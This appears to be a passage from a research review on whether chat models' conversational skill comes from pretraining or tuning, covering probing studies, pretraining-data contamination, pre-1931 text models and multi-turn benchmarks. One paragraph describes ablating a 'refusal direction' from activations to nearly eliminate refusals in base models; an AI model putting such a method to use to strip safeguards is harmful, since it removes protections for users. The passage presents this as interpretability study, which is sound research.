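A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. The last layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token. If tuning mainly affects style, one might expect it to change only the last few layers, where the model selects its words.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern. It compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, chosen because their developers had released versions with no preference tuning. One of its measures, centred kernel alignment, is close to 1 when two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to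 about 0.94 in the last layer. Fine-tuning hardly changed the average activation through most of the network but shifted it sharply in the final five layers.

The largest changes were in the last layers, but the most useful ones seem to have been in the middle. They divided the OLMo 2 models into five blocks of layers and fine-tuned only some of the blocks in each run. Training only the last block gave poor results on maths word problems. Training a middle block of the 7-billion-parameter model gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% when they trained every layer. A small change in the middle layers could therefore matter more than its size suggests.

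MT-Bench was one of the study's seven datasets, but the researchers report no separate results for its second turns. They also averaged the activations over each whole MT-Bench text, which would probably hide any change tuning made to how a model interprets one word in a follow-up, such as "it".

### Features that only the chat model has

Activations are hard to interpret as raw numbers, so researchers often break them down into features, each of which becomes active for a recognisable kind of text. A crosscoder is a small network that does this for two models at once. It learns a single list of features and gives each feature one direction in the base model's activations and another in the chat model's. If the base direction shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, which suggests that tuning created it.

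Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this conclusion is often wrong. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the standard method produced 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model. But the method penalises large directions during training, so it can erase the base direction of a feature that is only weaker in the base model, or use a combination of other features to describe the same concept there.

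To check for such errors, they calculated how strongly each feature helps to explain each model's activations. For a given feature, they found the multiplier $\beta$ that best fits the chat direction to the activations of each model, and took the ratio

$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Using versions of this ratio, they found that many supposedly new features looked much like shared ones. The standard method of counting new features therefore exaggerates how much tuning adds.

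A different training method wrongly identified fewer features as specific to the chat model. The features it identified respond to things such as chat template markers, false information, personal questions to the model and reasons for refusing a request. The template features fit the view that a model has to learn the markers for turn-taking after pretraining. These kinds of features have little to do with tracking what a user said earlier.

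That absence slightly favours pretraining as the source of tracking, but it is not reliable evidence, because Minder and colleagues examined only one middle layer of a model with about 2 billion parameters. Tuning could also teach a model to use an old feature in a new situation, and a search for new features would miss this. The text they fed to the models included chat data, but they did not design the comparison to test how either model handles a follow-up.

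### The assistant as a character

Consistency over a conversation includes keeping the same character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where a chat model's usual character comes from. They had chat models answer questions in 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the activations of the model behaving normally, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Adding this direction to a model's activations pushes the model towards its usual helpful character, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to adopt a different one.

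To test whether the axis exists before tuning, Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. Base models aren't trained to take turns, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to". Adding the axis made the completions describe supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. They conclude that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters in pretraining and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during tuning.

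This is good evidence, because a direction that represented nothing in the base models would be very unlikely to affect them so coherently. A second finding is that the main ways in which roles differ were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma. This finding is less secure, because the base model was processing answers that the chat version had written. As in the token comparison, some of the similarity may come from the text.

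The multi-turn tests used only chat models. Other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted the next reply's position along the axis fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly ($R^2 = 0.10$).

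Tuning therefore seems to give the model a default character that can still drift. A text predictor might well drift in the same way, since the character that best fits a conversation changes as the conversation does. But these tests don't show how much tuning improves consistency, because the researchers didn't put a prompted base model through the same 15 turns.

### Keeping track of a dialogue

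Tracking earlier turns is the skill most likely to be visible inside a model, since the model has to draw on information from those turns. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) looked for it in eight tuned models. They used multi-turn dialogues in which a user gives details of what they want, such as a name or a time, and the model has to write a database query. They trained simple classifiers to read the dialogue state from the model's activations.

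Just before a model wrote its query, the classifiers could identify the subjects and kinds of detail involved quite accurately, but the exact values much less accurately. They could identify a value 96% to 99% of the time from the activations at the words where it appeared, but only 18% to 31% of the time from the activations three turns later, when the model was about to write the query. The models evidently retrieved the values from the earlier words when needed. When the researchers blocked access to those words, accuracy on the values fell from between 47% and 61% to between 20% and 24%.

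This causes trouble when users change their minds. Both the old value and the new one remain readable at the places where they occurred, and both still affect what the model does. Right after a correction, all eight models depended more on the mention of the new value. Four turns later, four of the models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the mention of the old value.

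The earlier words stay available because later text can't alter the activations at earlier positions in these networks. Base models have the same architecture, so they must keep the earlier words too. The difficult part is deciding which value now applies and then using it, and tuned models are often bad at this even when they have the information. In five of the models, an add-on that read the internal signals and corrected the queries raised the share that were exactly right from 32% to 62%. Chat tuning had evidently left some of these models' abilities unused.

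Dokme and Heck tested no untuned models, so it is unclear whether tuning improved the skill at all. Their "Base LM" is the tuned model without their add-on. But they found large differences between tuned models. One test used pairs of dialogues that offered the same two values and differed only in a final cue, and a model had to choose the correct value in both. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did this for 2.7% of pairs and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for 72.1%. Size probably explains much of that gap, which would suggest that pretraining matters, but the two models also had different tuning.

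There is evidence that base models do a much simpler kind of tracking. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and change topic every four. They tried to read from the activations of ten models how many sentences had passed since each kind of change. They succeeded 84% to 96% of the time for language and 40% to 53% for topic, where guessing would give 33%. The ten included base models such as Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so a model can keep a rough record of two changing things at once without chat tuning.

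The documents weren't conversations, although a check on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues, gave broadly similar results. A more serious limit is that a classifier can find information a model doesn't use, and these models may make little use of the record. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet altered the stored count for language, the models' predictions for the next sentence didn't change in any consistent way.

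Most of these internal studies used single requests or ordinary documents, and their findings may not carry over to conversation. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) examines an internal signal that a request is missing information the model needs, which a model would have to detect before asking for clarification. In one model, the direction that carried this signal in single requests was about 81 degrees from the direction that carried it in conversations, close to the roughly 90 degrees expected for unrelated directions. Removing the model's own replies from the conversations reduced the angle only to about 79 degrees.

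A detector built on single requests scored 0.79 in conversations, compared with about 0.5 for chance. But a predictor using only how far each conversation had progressed scored 0.93, so the detector's score is not very impressive. If a model represents an incomplete request so differently during a conversation, finding the same single-turn features in a base model and its chat version is weak evidence that the two would handle a follow-up alike.

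## Conversation in the pretraining data

So far, this report has used base models as evidence of what a model learns from text before anyone tunes it to be an assistant. That works only if the pretraining text doesn't already contain conversations with assistants. A base model trained on millions of them may have learned to converse in much the same way as a chat model, but earlier in its training.

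Pretraining could supply conversational ability in three ways. The model can learn from conversations in forums, interviews, scripts and novels. It can learn from the output of earlier chat models, which people have posted on the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers can also add instructions and dialogues to the training data, either throughout pretraining or in mid-training.

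In all three cases, the ability literally comes from pretraining. But only the human conversations support the strong form of the claim, that a model learns to converse by predicting what people write. ChatGPT transcripts reflect ChatGPT's own alignment tuning, and developers could just as well put the instructions they add to pretraining into a fine-tuning set.

### Conversations between people

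Ordinary web text contains a lot of human conversation. Rae and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher on dialogue taken entirely from its pretraining data, and their strict rule about alternating speakers would have excluded most forum threads and most dialogue in fiction.

The best evidence that human conversation can be enough is that some models can converse even though their pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Gopher and Anthropic's base models held their prompted conversations in 2021, a year before any ChatGPT transcripts existed. The pretraining text of Llama-2-7B, the model in the Bloody Mary conversation, ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Meta hasn't published that text, so outsiders can't rule out that it included instructions.

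The higher scores on follow-up questions come from newer models. Llama-3.1-8B's pretraining text, for example, runs into 2023 and could include many chatbot conversations. Older models are better evidence of what a model learns from human-written text, but that evidence is mostly a few transcripts and some preference ratings.

### Text written by earlier chatbots

At least one recent base model seems to have been trained on a good deal of text by or about ChatGPT. Lin, the URIAL paper's first author, set up a public demo in which people could talk to base models through that prompt. He noticed that Meta's base Llama-3-8B "often thinks it is built by OpenAI". The remark is informal and not backed by a count. The model could have learned the association from transcripts in which ChatGPT introduces itself, or from news articles about AI assistants, which would have taught it little about conversation.

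It is hard to be sure that a recent base model was not trained on other models' output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as its most important base model because this can't be ruled out for newer ones such as Llama and Mistral. The paper compares davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is uncontaminated.

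Declining a harmful request is typical of a chat model, so refusals by base models may give some idea of what chatbot text adds to pretraining. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to their chat versions, and counted the replies that began with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat versions refused 90%. The first LLaMA-7B, one of the three base models, refused about half, although its pretraining text predates ChatGPT. In a separate check, Pythia-12B, whose training data are public, refused 13%.

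A model evidently doesn't need to be trained on ChatGPT transcripts to refuse requests. People on the web often write that they can't help with something because they don't know how, and many of LLaMA's refusals were similar, either short and blunt replies or claims not to understand the request. The other two base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chat model's.

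The researchers also compared how the models produce refusals internally. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction $\hat{r}$ (scaled to length 1). They then removed that direction from every activation $c$ by computing

$$c' = c - (c \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

This almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Gemma and Qwen, as it does in many chat models. It didn't work in the base LLaMA, although it did in Vicuna, LLaMA's chat version. Chat tuning therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism that the two newer base models already had, and to change LLaMA more deeply. Chatbot text in pretraining would explain the difference, but so would LLaMA being older and weaker, and three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

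Conversation may well follow the same pattern, with a model learning from human text to answer a follow-up at all and from chatbot text to answer it as an assistant would. If so, newer base models should need less prompting or tuning than older ones to hold a conversation, and some of their ability to do so would trace back to the alignment tuning of ChatGPT.

### Instructions that developers add

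Some readers of the refusal experiment objected that the newer models weren't really base models. They pointed to Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. Alibaba states that, as with its previous models, it put "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining to make the model better at following instructions and learning from its prompt. It also used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which might also affect how the model responds to harmful requests.

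Others replied that these models still learned by predicting the next token, and that it hardly matters whether the instructions come early or late in training. One critic partly backed down because LLaMA, an older model, also refused requests.

The reply is reasonable as a definition of a base model, but it doesn't help settle where an ability comes from. Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining and differs mainly in its text. If developers put the same text into both stages, an ability that was present before tuning may have come from that text rather than from ordinary writing.

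Qwen 1.5's pretraining data may even have included its chat template. The researchers found that the base model handled the template's markers well, whereas the base version of Gemma 2 mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when they used Gemma's. Since the markers are arbitrary, Qwen can't have learned their meaning from human conversation. But a model can sometimes infer the meaning of unfamiliar markers, as Llama 2's base model did in Huang and colleagues' pilot test. That model didn't stop reliably, and reliable stopping would be better evidence that a base model had been trained on the template.

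#### How much instruction data a base model may have read

Most developers don't publish how much instruction data they add, but AI2 does. It didn't intentionally add any to the first OLMo. For OLMo 2, it assembled a pool of mid-training text that included 17.0 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports that all the later tuning data for the largest OLMo 2 model comes to 1.6 billion tokens. The pool therefore held more than ten times as much instruction data as was used to turn the base model into an assistant, although a model doesn't necessarily train on everything in the pool.

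AI2's next recipe goes further. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists what went into the 100 billion tokens of mid-training:

| Mid-training text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN instructions | 5.0 billion | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning data from Tülu 3, an earlier AI2 chat model | 1.1 billion | 1.1% |
| Synthetic reasoning text, seven sets | 7.5 billion | 7.5% |

The reasoning text includes traces in which chat models such as Gemini work through a problem before answering. The Tülu data alone contain three times as many conversations as were used to turn LLaMA-13B into Vicuna, and nearly 1,500 times as many examples as Zhou and colleagues used for LIMA. AI2 still calls the resulting model, Olmo 3 Base, a base model.

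If Olmo 3 Base conversed well after being tuned on only thirty dialogues, that would be weak evidence about what a model learns from human writing, because the model had already been trained on more than a billion tokens of an assistant's answers. Comparisons of base and chat models have the same problem. The study that found only small changes in most layers of OLMo 2 after fine-tuning used a base model that had probably been trained on many instructions, and the changes might have been larger if it had not.

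FLAN consists mostly of single tasks, so it probably teaches little about follow-ups directly. But Zhao and colleagues improved second-turn scores by fine-tuning only on single requests, and instructions in mid-training could have the same effect.

### Pretraining on nothing but conversation

If models learn to converse from human conversation, a model trained only on conversation should be good at it. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, with 135 million parameters, for BabyLM, a competition for models that learn from about as much language as a child hears. The training text was 10 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcripts of young children talking with their caregivers. They split the transcripts into groups of three consecutive utterances and kept the speaker labels. In one group, a child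 says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

To test the model on dialogue, the researchers took something a caregiver said and paired it with either the child's real reply or a random utterance by a child. The model passed if it gave the real reply a higher probability than the random one. The researchers matched the two replies in length and left out real replies that reused the caregiver's words, so the model couldn't succeed just by matching vocabulary. Guessing would score 50%.

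They then tried to improve the model with two kinds of preference tuning. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes its own replies and a reward function scores them. The baseline in the table is the organisers' model, which trained on a broader mix of text:

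| Test | Dialogue only | After DPO | After PPO, four rewards | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or random reply | 64.3 | 68.4 | 60.6–63.7 | 58.1 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 56.1 | 55.6 | 55.1–56.4 | 72.2 |
| Grammar with simple words (Zorro) | 65.5 | 64.8 | 62.5–65.2 | 77.7 |
| Tracking objects through a text | 30.7 | 32.7 | 16.2–36.0 | 28.1 |
| Language understanding after fine-tuning (GLUE) | 51.8 | 51.7 | 51.1–52.1 | 67.9 |

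Pretraining on dialogue made the model about 6 points better than the baseline at recognising real replies, but 12 to 16 points worse on grammar and general understanding. It still picked the wrong reply more than a third of the time. The comparison is also rough, because the organisers built the baseline separately, and the standard BabyLM text is itself about 30% speech to children.

DPO added another 4 points, but the researchers had trained the model on 18,000 pairs of exactly the kind in the test. When they replaced the children's real replies with ones written by a Llama model, the gain shrank to about half a point. All four PPO rewards lowered the dialogue score. They scored the model's replies by word overlap with a Llama reply, similarity of meaning, a chat model's grade, and the probability Llama assigned to them. At this scale, tuning improved the dialogue score only when it trained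 the tested skill directly on real conversations.

The experiment suggests that a model learns something from dialogue about how replies relate to what came before, but needs much else to converse well. Because it used so few words and no adult conversations, the experiment can't show how a large model would turn out.

Others have pretrained small models on conversations with assistants. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to build a model small enough to run on a smartwatch. It writes the first four to eight words of an answer, and a much larger model elsewhere continues it. The team trained models of 8.8 to 29.5 million parameters from scratch on 1.5 billion tokens of multi-turn chat, with special tokens to mark the turns, and then fine-tuned them on 323 million more. The pretraining text came entirely from datasets that other developers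 had compiled for supervised fine-tuning.

GPT-4o graded short answers from these models to questions such as requests for advice, and the largest ones beat some tuned models with more than four times as many parameters. A 135-million-parameter model with more extensive tuning scored higher still. The grader was told not to mark answers down for being brief or cut off, which suits a model that only has to begin a reply. The models in the comparison also differ in size, training text and tuning, so the result doesn't show how much pretraining on chat contributed.

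These models learned to converse during pretraining, but from the kind of text normally used for tuning, so naming the stage explains little about where the ability came from.

### Models that have never read a chatbot

A model trained only on old text avoids the problem of chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data. The largest such model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

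To turn talkie into a conversation partner, its developers first fine-tuned it on requests and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then used DPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging talkie's replies to invented prompts, some of which asked it to continue a conversation of several turns. On prompts held back for testing, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6 to remove what they call "persistent rough edges in its conversational abilities".

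That last step suggests that talkie was still weak at conversation after training on old books and a fair amount of tuning. It isn't clear whether it failed to follow the conversation or just didn't behave as people now expect an assistant to. The rise from 2.0 to 3.4 doesn't settle this, because the score measures instruction-following in general. Claude also judged answers during training, so talkie may partly have learned to produce answers that Claude rates highly. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles after reinforcement learning, a style it probably learned from that training rather than from etiquette manuals.

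The chat version of talkie therefore learned from chatbots during tuning, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge this modern influence. They don't report how the untuned model converses when given a prompt like Gopher's, which would better test whether conversational ability comes from pretraining.

#### Answering questions before and after tuning

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) give a before-and-after comparison for single questions in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913, and took more care to keep modern language out of the tuning. They built each answer from a passage in an old document, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the matching requests for a first set of 1,000, which people then reviewed, and a version of TypewriterLM wrote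 the requests for a much larger set.

They asked TypewriterLM and talkie about historical events from before each model's cutoff. Another language model checked whether each answer added correct information to what the question had already given away:

| Model | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 6.1% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.1% | 20.3% |
| talkie | 8.8% | 53.3% |

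Tuning on just over a thousand examples more than tripled TypewriterLM's score, and tuning on about 280 times as many did no better. So few examples can't have taught the model about many of the 576 events in its test, so it must have learned more in pretraining than it could express before tuning. When the judge also required the correct year, the model tuned on the larger set scored higher, at 6.2% against 3.6%. The case is weaker for talkie because its tuning sources included encyclopedias, which could have taught it some of the facts.

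This agrees with what Hewitt and colleagues found for modern base models, and here chatbot text in pretraining can't be the reason. Some later text did leak into both models' training data. Talkie can produce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and an early version of TypewriterLM generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because a long-running government journal was filed under the year it began. Such leaks affect the models' historical knowledge but hardly affect their conversational ability, since these journals contain no chatbot transcripts.

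The tuned TypewriterLM performed nearly as well as GPT-1900, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1900 and tuned on answers from modern language models. Across 376 requests that a model of that period could plausibly answer, GPT-4o-mini preferred the TypewriterLM version tuned on 1,030 examples 46.5% of the time. GPT-1900's developer used far more examples, with 32,489 pairs for the version described in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. A model can apparently learn to answer requests acceptably without copying a chatbot's answers, though TypewriterLM had the advantage of being twice as large.

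None of these tests includes a follow-up question, although Luo and colleagues copied LIMA's design and included thirty dialogues among the 1,030 examples. Half of the dialogues came from catechisms and from writers such as Lucian and Dickens, and half from parliamentary debates, with a politician's words as the assistant's reply. Tuning the base model with and without the dialogues, then testing both versions on follow-up questions, would repeat LIMA's experiment on a model whose pretraining data contained no chatbot text.

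#### Why old text is a hard test

The smallest of these models, Mr. Chatterbox, converses badly. It has 340 million parameters and was trained on 28,035 Victorian books. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, found it hard to get a useful answer from it. When he asked how to behave at dinner, it replied that such trivialities could hardly engage his attention. He then asked for good topics, and it recommended "the most pressing subjects of our society" without naming one.

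Its developer, Trip Venturella, first tried to tune it on human dialogue, but plays by Wilde and Shaw contained too few exchanges, and dialogue he extracted from the books gave poor results. It behaved like a chatbot only after he tuned it on conversations written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Literary dialogue may be poor training data for assistant behaviour in particular, rather than for conversation in general, because people in novels and plays seldom ask for information and get a full answer. The model was also very small, and Willison guesses that it would need at least four times as much text to become a useful conversational partner.

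Even the larger models are at a disadvantage unrelated to chatbots, because the old text they train on comes from scanning software that makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computing power, models trained on such scans did only 30% as well as models trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%.

Old text also lacks the web's forums and chat logs, where people ask strangers questions and follow up on the answers. Collections of recorded speech or dialogue (parliamentary debates, trials at the Old Bailey and a set of early dialogues) make up about 233 million tokens, or 0.4%, of TypewriterLM's training text. The books add an unknown amount of fictional conversation. So when a model trained on old text converses badly, the cause could be that its training data contains no chatbots or that it contains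 too little conversation between people.

### The missing experiment

To separate these causes, researchers would have to pretrain the same model twice, once on text that includes conversations and once with the conversations replaced by an equal amount of ordinary prose. They would then have to prompt and tune both versions in the same way. Nobody appears to have done this with a model large enough to converse well. A third version could keep the human conversations but leave out chatbot text and instructions.

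Suppose $s_m^{+}$ is the score on follow-up questions of the model that read conversations, and $s_m^{-}$ is the score of the one that didn't, where $m$ is the method used to make them converse, such as a prompt or fine-tuning on a thousand examples. The contribution of conversation in pretraining is then

$$D_m = s_m^{+} - s_m^{-}.$$

If the difference were large with prompting alone but vanished after light tuning, that would mean a little tuning can teach what the pretraining text left out. If the difference survived extensive tuning, pretraining on conversation would supply something that is hard to add later. The difference could also be small throughout. Conversational ability could then still come from pretraining, but from general skills, such as tracking what a pronoun refers to through a chapter, that a model can learn from prose without dialogue.

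Removing conversations from the pretraining data would be difficult. A filter can find interviews with labelled speakers fairly easily, but dialogue in novels is mixed with narration, and letters and essays often answer earlier ones. Researchers would have to decide how much of this material counts as conversation.

The closest thing available is a second version of talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained with the same architecture and amount of computation but on modern web text, and released for controlled comparisons in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The two models do about equally well on basic language understanding and on working with numbers. Giving both the same multi-turn prompt, and then the same tuning, would take much less computation than pretraining a new pair. But web text differs from old books in subject matter and transcription quality as well as in how much conversation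 it contains, so if the modern model handled follow-ups better, any of these differences could be the reason. A tie would be more informative, since it would suggest that a model can do without the web's conversations.

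## What tuning adds to and removes from longer conversations

Experiments on prompting and fine-tuning have mostly used conversations of one or two turns. Longer conversations should reveal more of what tuning fails to teach, because openly documented tuning data consist mainly of single requests and answers. Researchers have tested dozens of released chat models on longer conversations, but rarely the base models they were tuned from. The results are therefore better evidence of how well current tuning prepares a model for conversation than of what the model could do before tuning.

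### Thirteen tasks and three pairs of models

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that neither common alignment techniques nor designs specific to chat clearly improve multi-turn ability, a prominent result that seems to count against tuning. The study tested 21 chat models on 1,388 conversations, which average three turns each and cover 13 tasks, such as recalling an early detail, working out what a pronoun refers to, defending a correct answer when the user wrongly objects, and asking what an unclear request means. GPT-4 wrote the conversations, people selected the good ones, and GPT-4 then marked each reply from 1 to 10. A conversation's score is its lowest mark, since one bad reply can spoil the rest.

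The conclusion about alignment rests on three pairs of models, each with one model that had only supervised fine-tuning and one that also had preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the average score by 0.16 for InternLM2-Chat-7B and by 0.10 for the 20-billion-parameter version, and lowered it by 0.06 for Mistral-7B. The comparison shows that preference tuning added little to what the models could already do after supervised fine-tuning. Because none of the pairs includes a base model, it doesn't show how much of that ability came from supervised fine-tuning.

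The conclusion about chat-specific designs rests on two models, Baize-13B and UltraLM-13B, whose developers trained them on conversations in which GPT models played both sides. They scored 6.12 and 4.61, while Vicuna-13B scored 6.37 and Llama-2-13B-chat 7.15. All four are chat models, so this is a comparison between kinds of tuning. UltraLM also scored below 3 on both tasks that require a model to rephrase its last answer, while Vicuna scored nearly 8. Such a specific failure probably comes from something in UltraLM's own training.

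On individual tasks, 16 of the 18 models in the main results scored above 7.6 at working out what pronouns refer to, but eight scored below 5.5 at asking for clarification. This fits the idea that keeping track of a conversation and taking initiative in it have different origins. A larger base model helps with initiative in some families but not in others. Qwen's clarification score rose from 5.41 to 8.21 between 7 and 14 billion parameters, while InternLM2's stayed at about 4.9 between 7 and 20 billion. In one failed conversation, the user asks for a synonym but leaves out the word. The model picks "happy" instead of asking for it, and answers "joyful".

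Even these scores may overstate the models' initiative, because Bai and colleagues filled in the conversation history with good replies prepared in advance instead of the models' own. When they let one model, ChatGLM3-6B, continue from its own replies in two tasks, its scores fell as the conversation went on, whereas they rose with the prepared history. In the clarification task, the prepared replies show an assistant asking questions, so a model can copy this behavior from the history, much as Gopher could from its prompt.

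### Comparing a model with itself

A low score late in a conversation may just mean that the last request was difficult. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *TURNWISE* by comparing each model's answer at the end of a conversation with its answer to the same request asked alone. They took requests from AlpacaEval and added related user messages before each one, for up to eight user messages in total. GPT-4 wrote the replies to the earlier messages. The tested model answered only the last message, and GPT-4.1 judged whether that answer was better than the single-turn one. A win rate of 50% would mean that the history made no difference.

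They also compared each answer with a single-turn answer from GPT-4, with a correction for length. The last column below shows how much the model's win rate against GPT-4 changed when it had the history:

| Model | Wins against its own single-turn answers | Change in win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 38.9% | −5.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 34.0% | −7.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% | −0.8 |
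| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | +2.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | −1.3 |

Nine of the ten models tested, including GPT-5 Chat, did worse after a conversation than without one. Within the Olmo, Qwen and Llama families, the larger model fell short of its own single-turn answers more often than the smaller one did. More pretraining capacity doesn't seem to fix the problem, although better single-turn answers are also harder to match.

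The two columns sometimes show conflicting results. Llama 3.1 8B usually loses to its own single-turn answers, yet it does slightly better against GPT-4 with the conversation history than without it. Answer length may be one reason, because the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, while the comparison with the model itself uses a plain win rate. If a model writes shorter answers later in a conversation, as people do, that could lower its plain win rate even if the quality of its answers hasn't declined.

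The test also leaves out most of what makes a follow-up difficult. Every final request has to make sense without the earlier conversation so that it can be asked alone, so a model never has to work out what "it" means or which draft the user wants changed. Graf and colleagues measured whether the conversation history distracts a model from a request it could otherwise answer, and found that the history usually does.

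### Requests that arrive in pieces

The conversation history matters much more when the request is spread across several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next.

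"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 chat models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, in which the models received an instruction piece by piece. On average, they scored 39% lower than when they received the full instruction at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message. The strongest models of the time lost about as much as the weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its single-turn performance, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 62.5%.

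Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and separated two kinds of loss. If $S$ is the set of ten scores for one instruction, then

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. Moving from one message to a conversation lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The models often combined facts from several messages in one run and failed to in the next, whereas a model without that ability would fail much more consistently.

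The failures tend to begin with an early answer. The models guess at missing details, propose a full solution before they have the facts, and then rely too much on that solution when new facts arrive. Two further tests, on four of the six tasks, show how much the earlier exchange gets in the way:

| How the model receives the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
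| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message lists everything the model needs, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than when it gets the same list with no conversation before it. Since no information is missing, its own earlier attempts presumably cause the drop. Conversation length alone doesn't explain it. Neither model did noticeably worse when each message supplied two more sentences of a document to translate, because the models could translate each sentence without revising the others.

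Answering too early looks like a habit from tuning, since most tuning examples pair a request with a finished answer. But Laban and Hayashi tested only chat models, and a base model prompted with questions and answers might also answer too early. They also didn't tell the models that more information was coming, which may have made early answers more likely. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop in performance comes from a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, and isn't evidence that the models lack capability. The high scores in the models' best runs are consistent with that.

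### Newer models and rejected suggestions

Chat models from 2026 still have the problem, except perhaps in programming. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the split tasks and tested eight models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with one complete message to 55.4% in conversation.

The drop in accuracy varied widely by subject. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also fell only slightly on code, from 98% to 95%, whereas GPT-4.1's code score in the 2025 experiment fell from 96.6 to 72.6. The researchers suggest that recent work on coding agents may have helped. If so, developers can train this weakness away, at least in one field.

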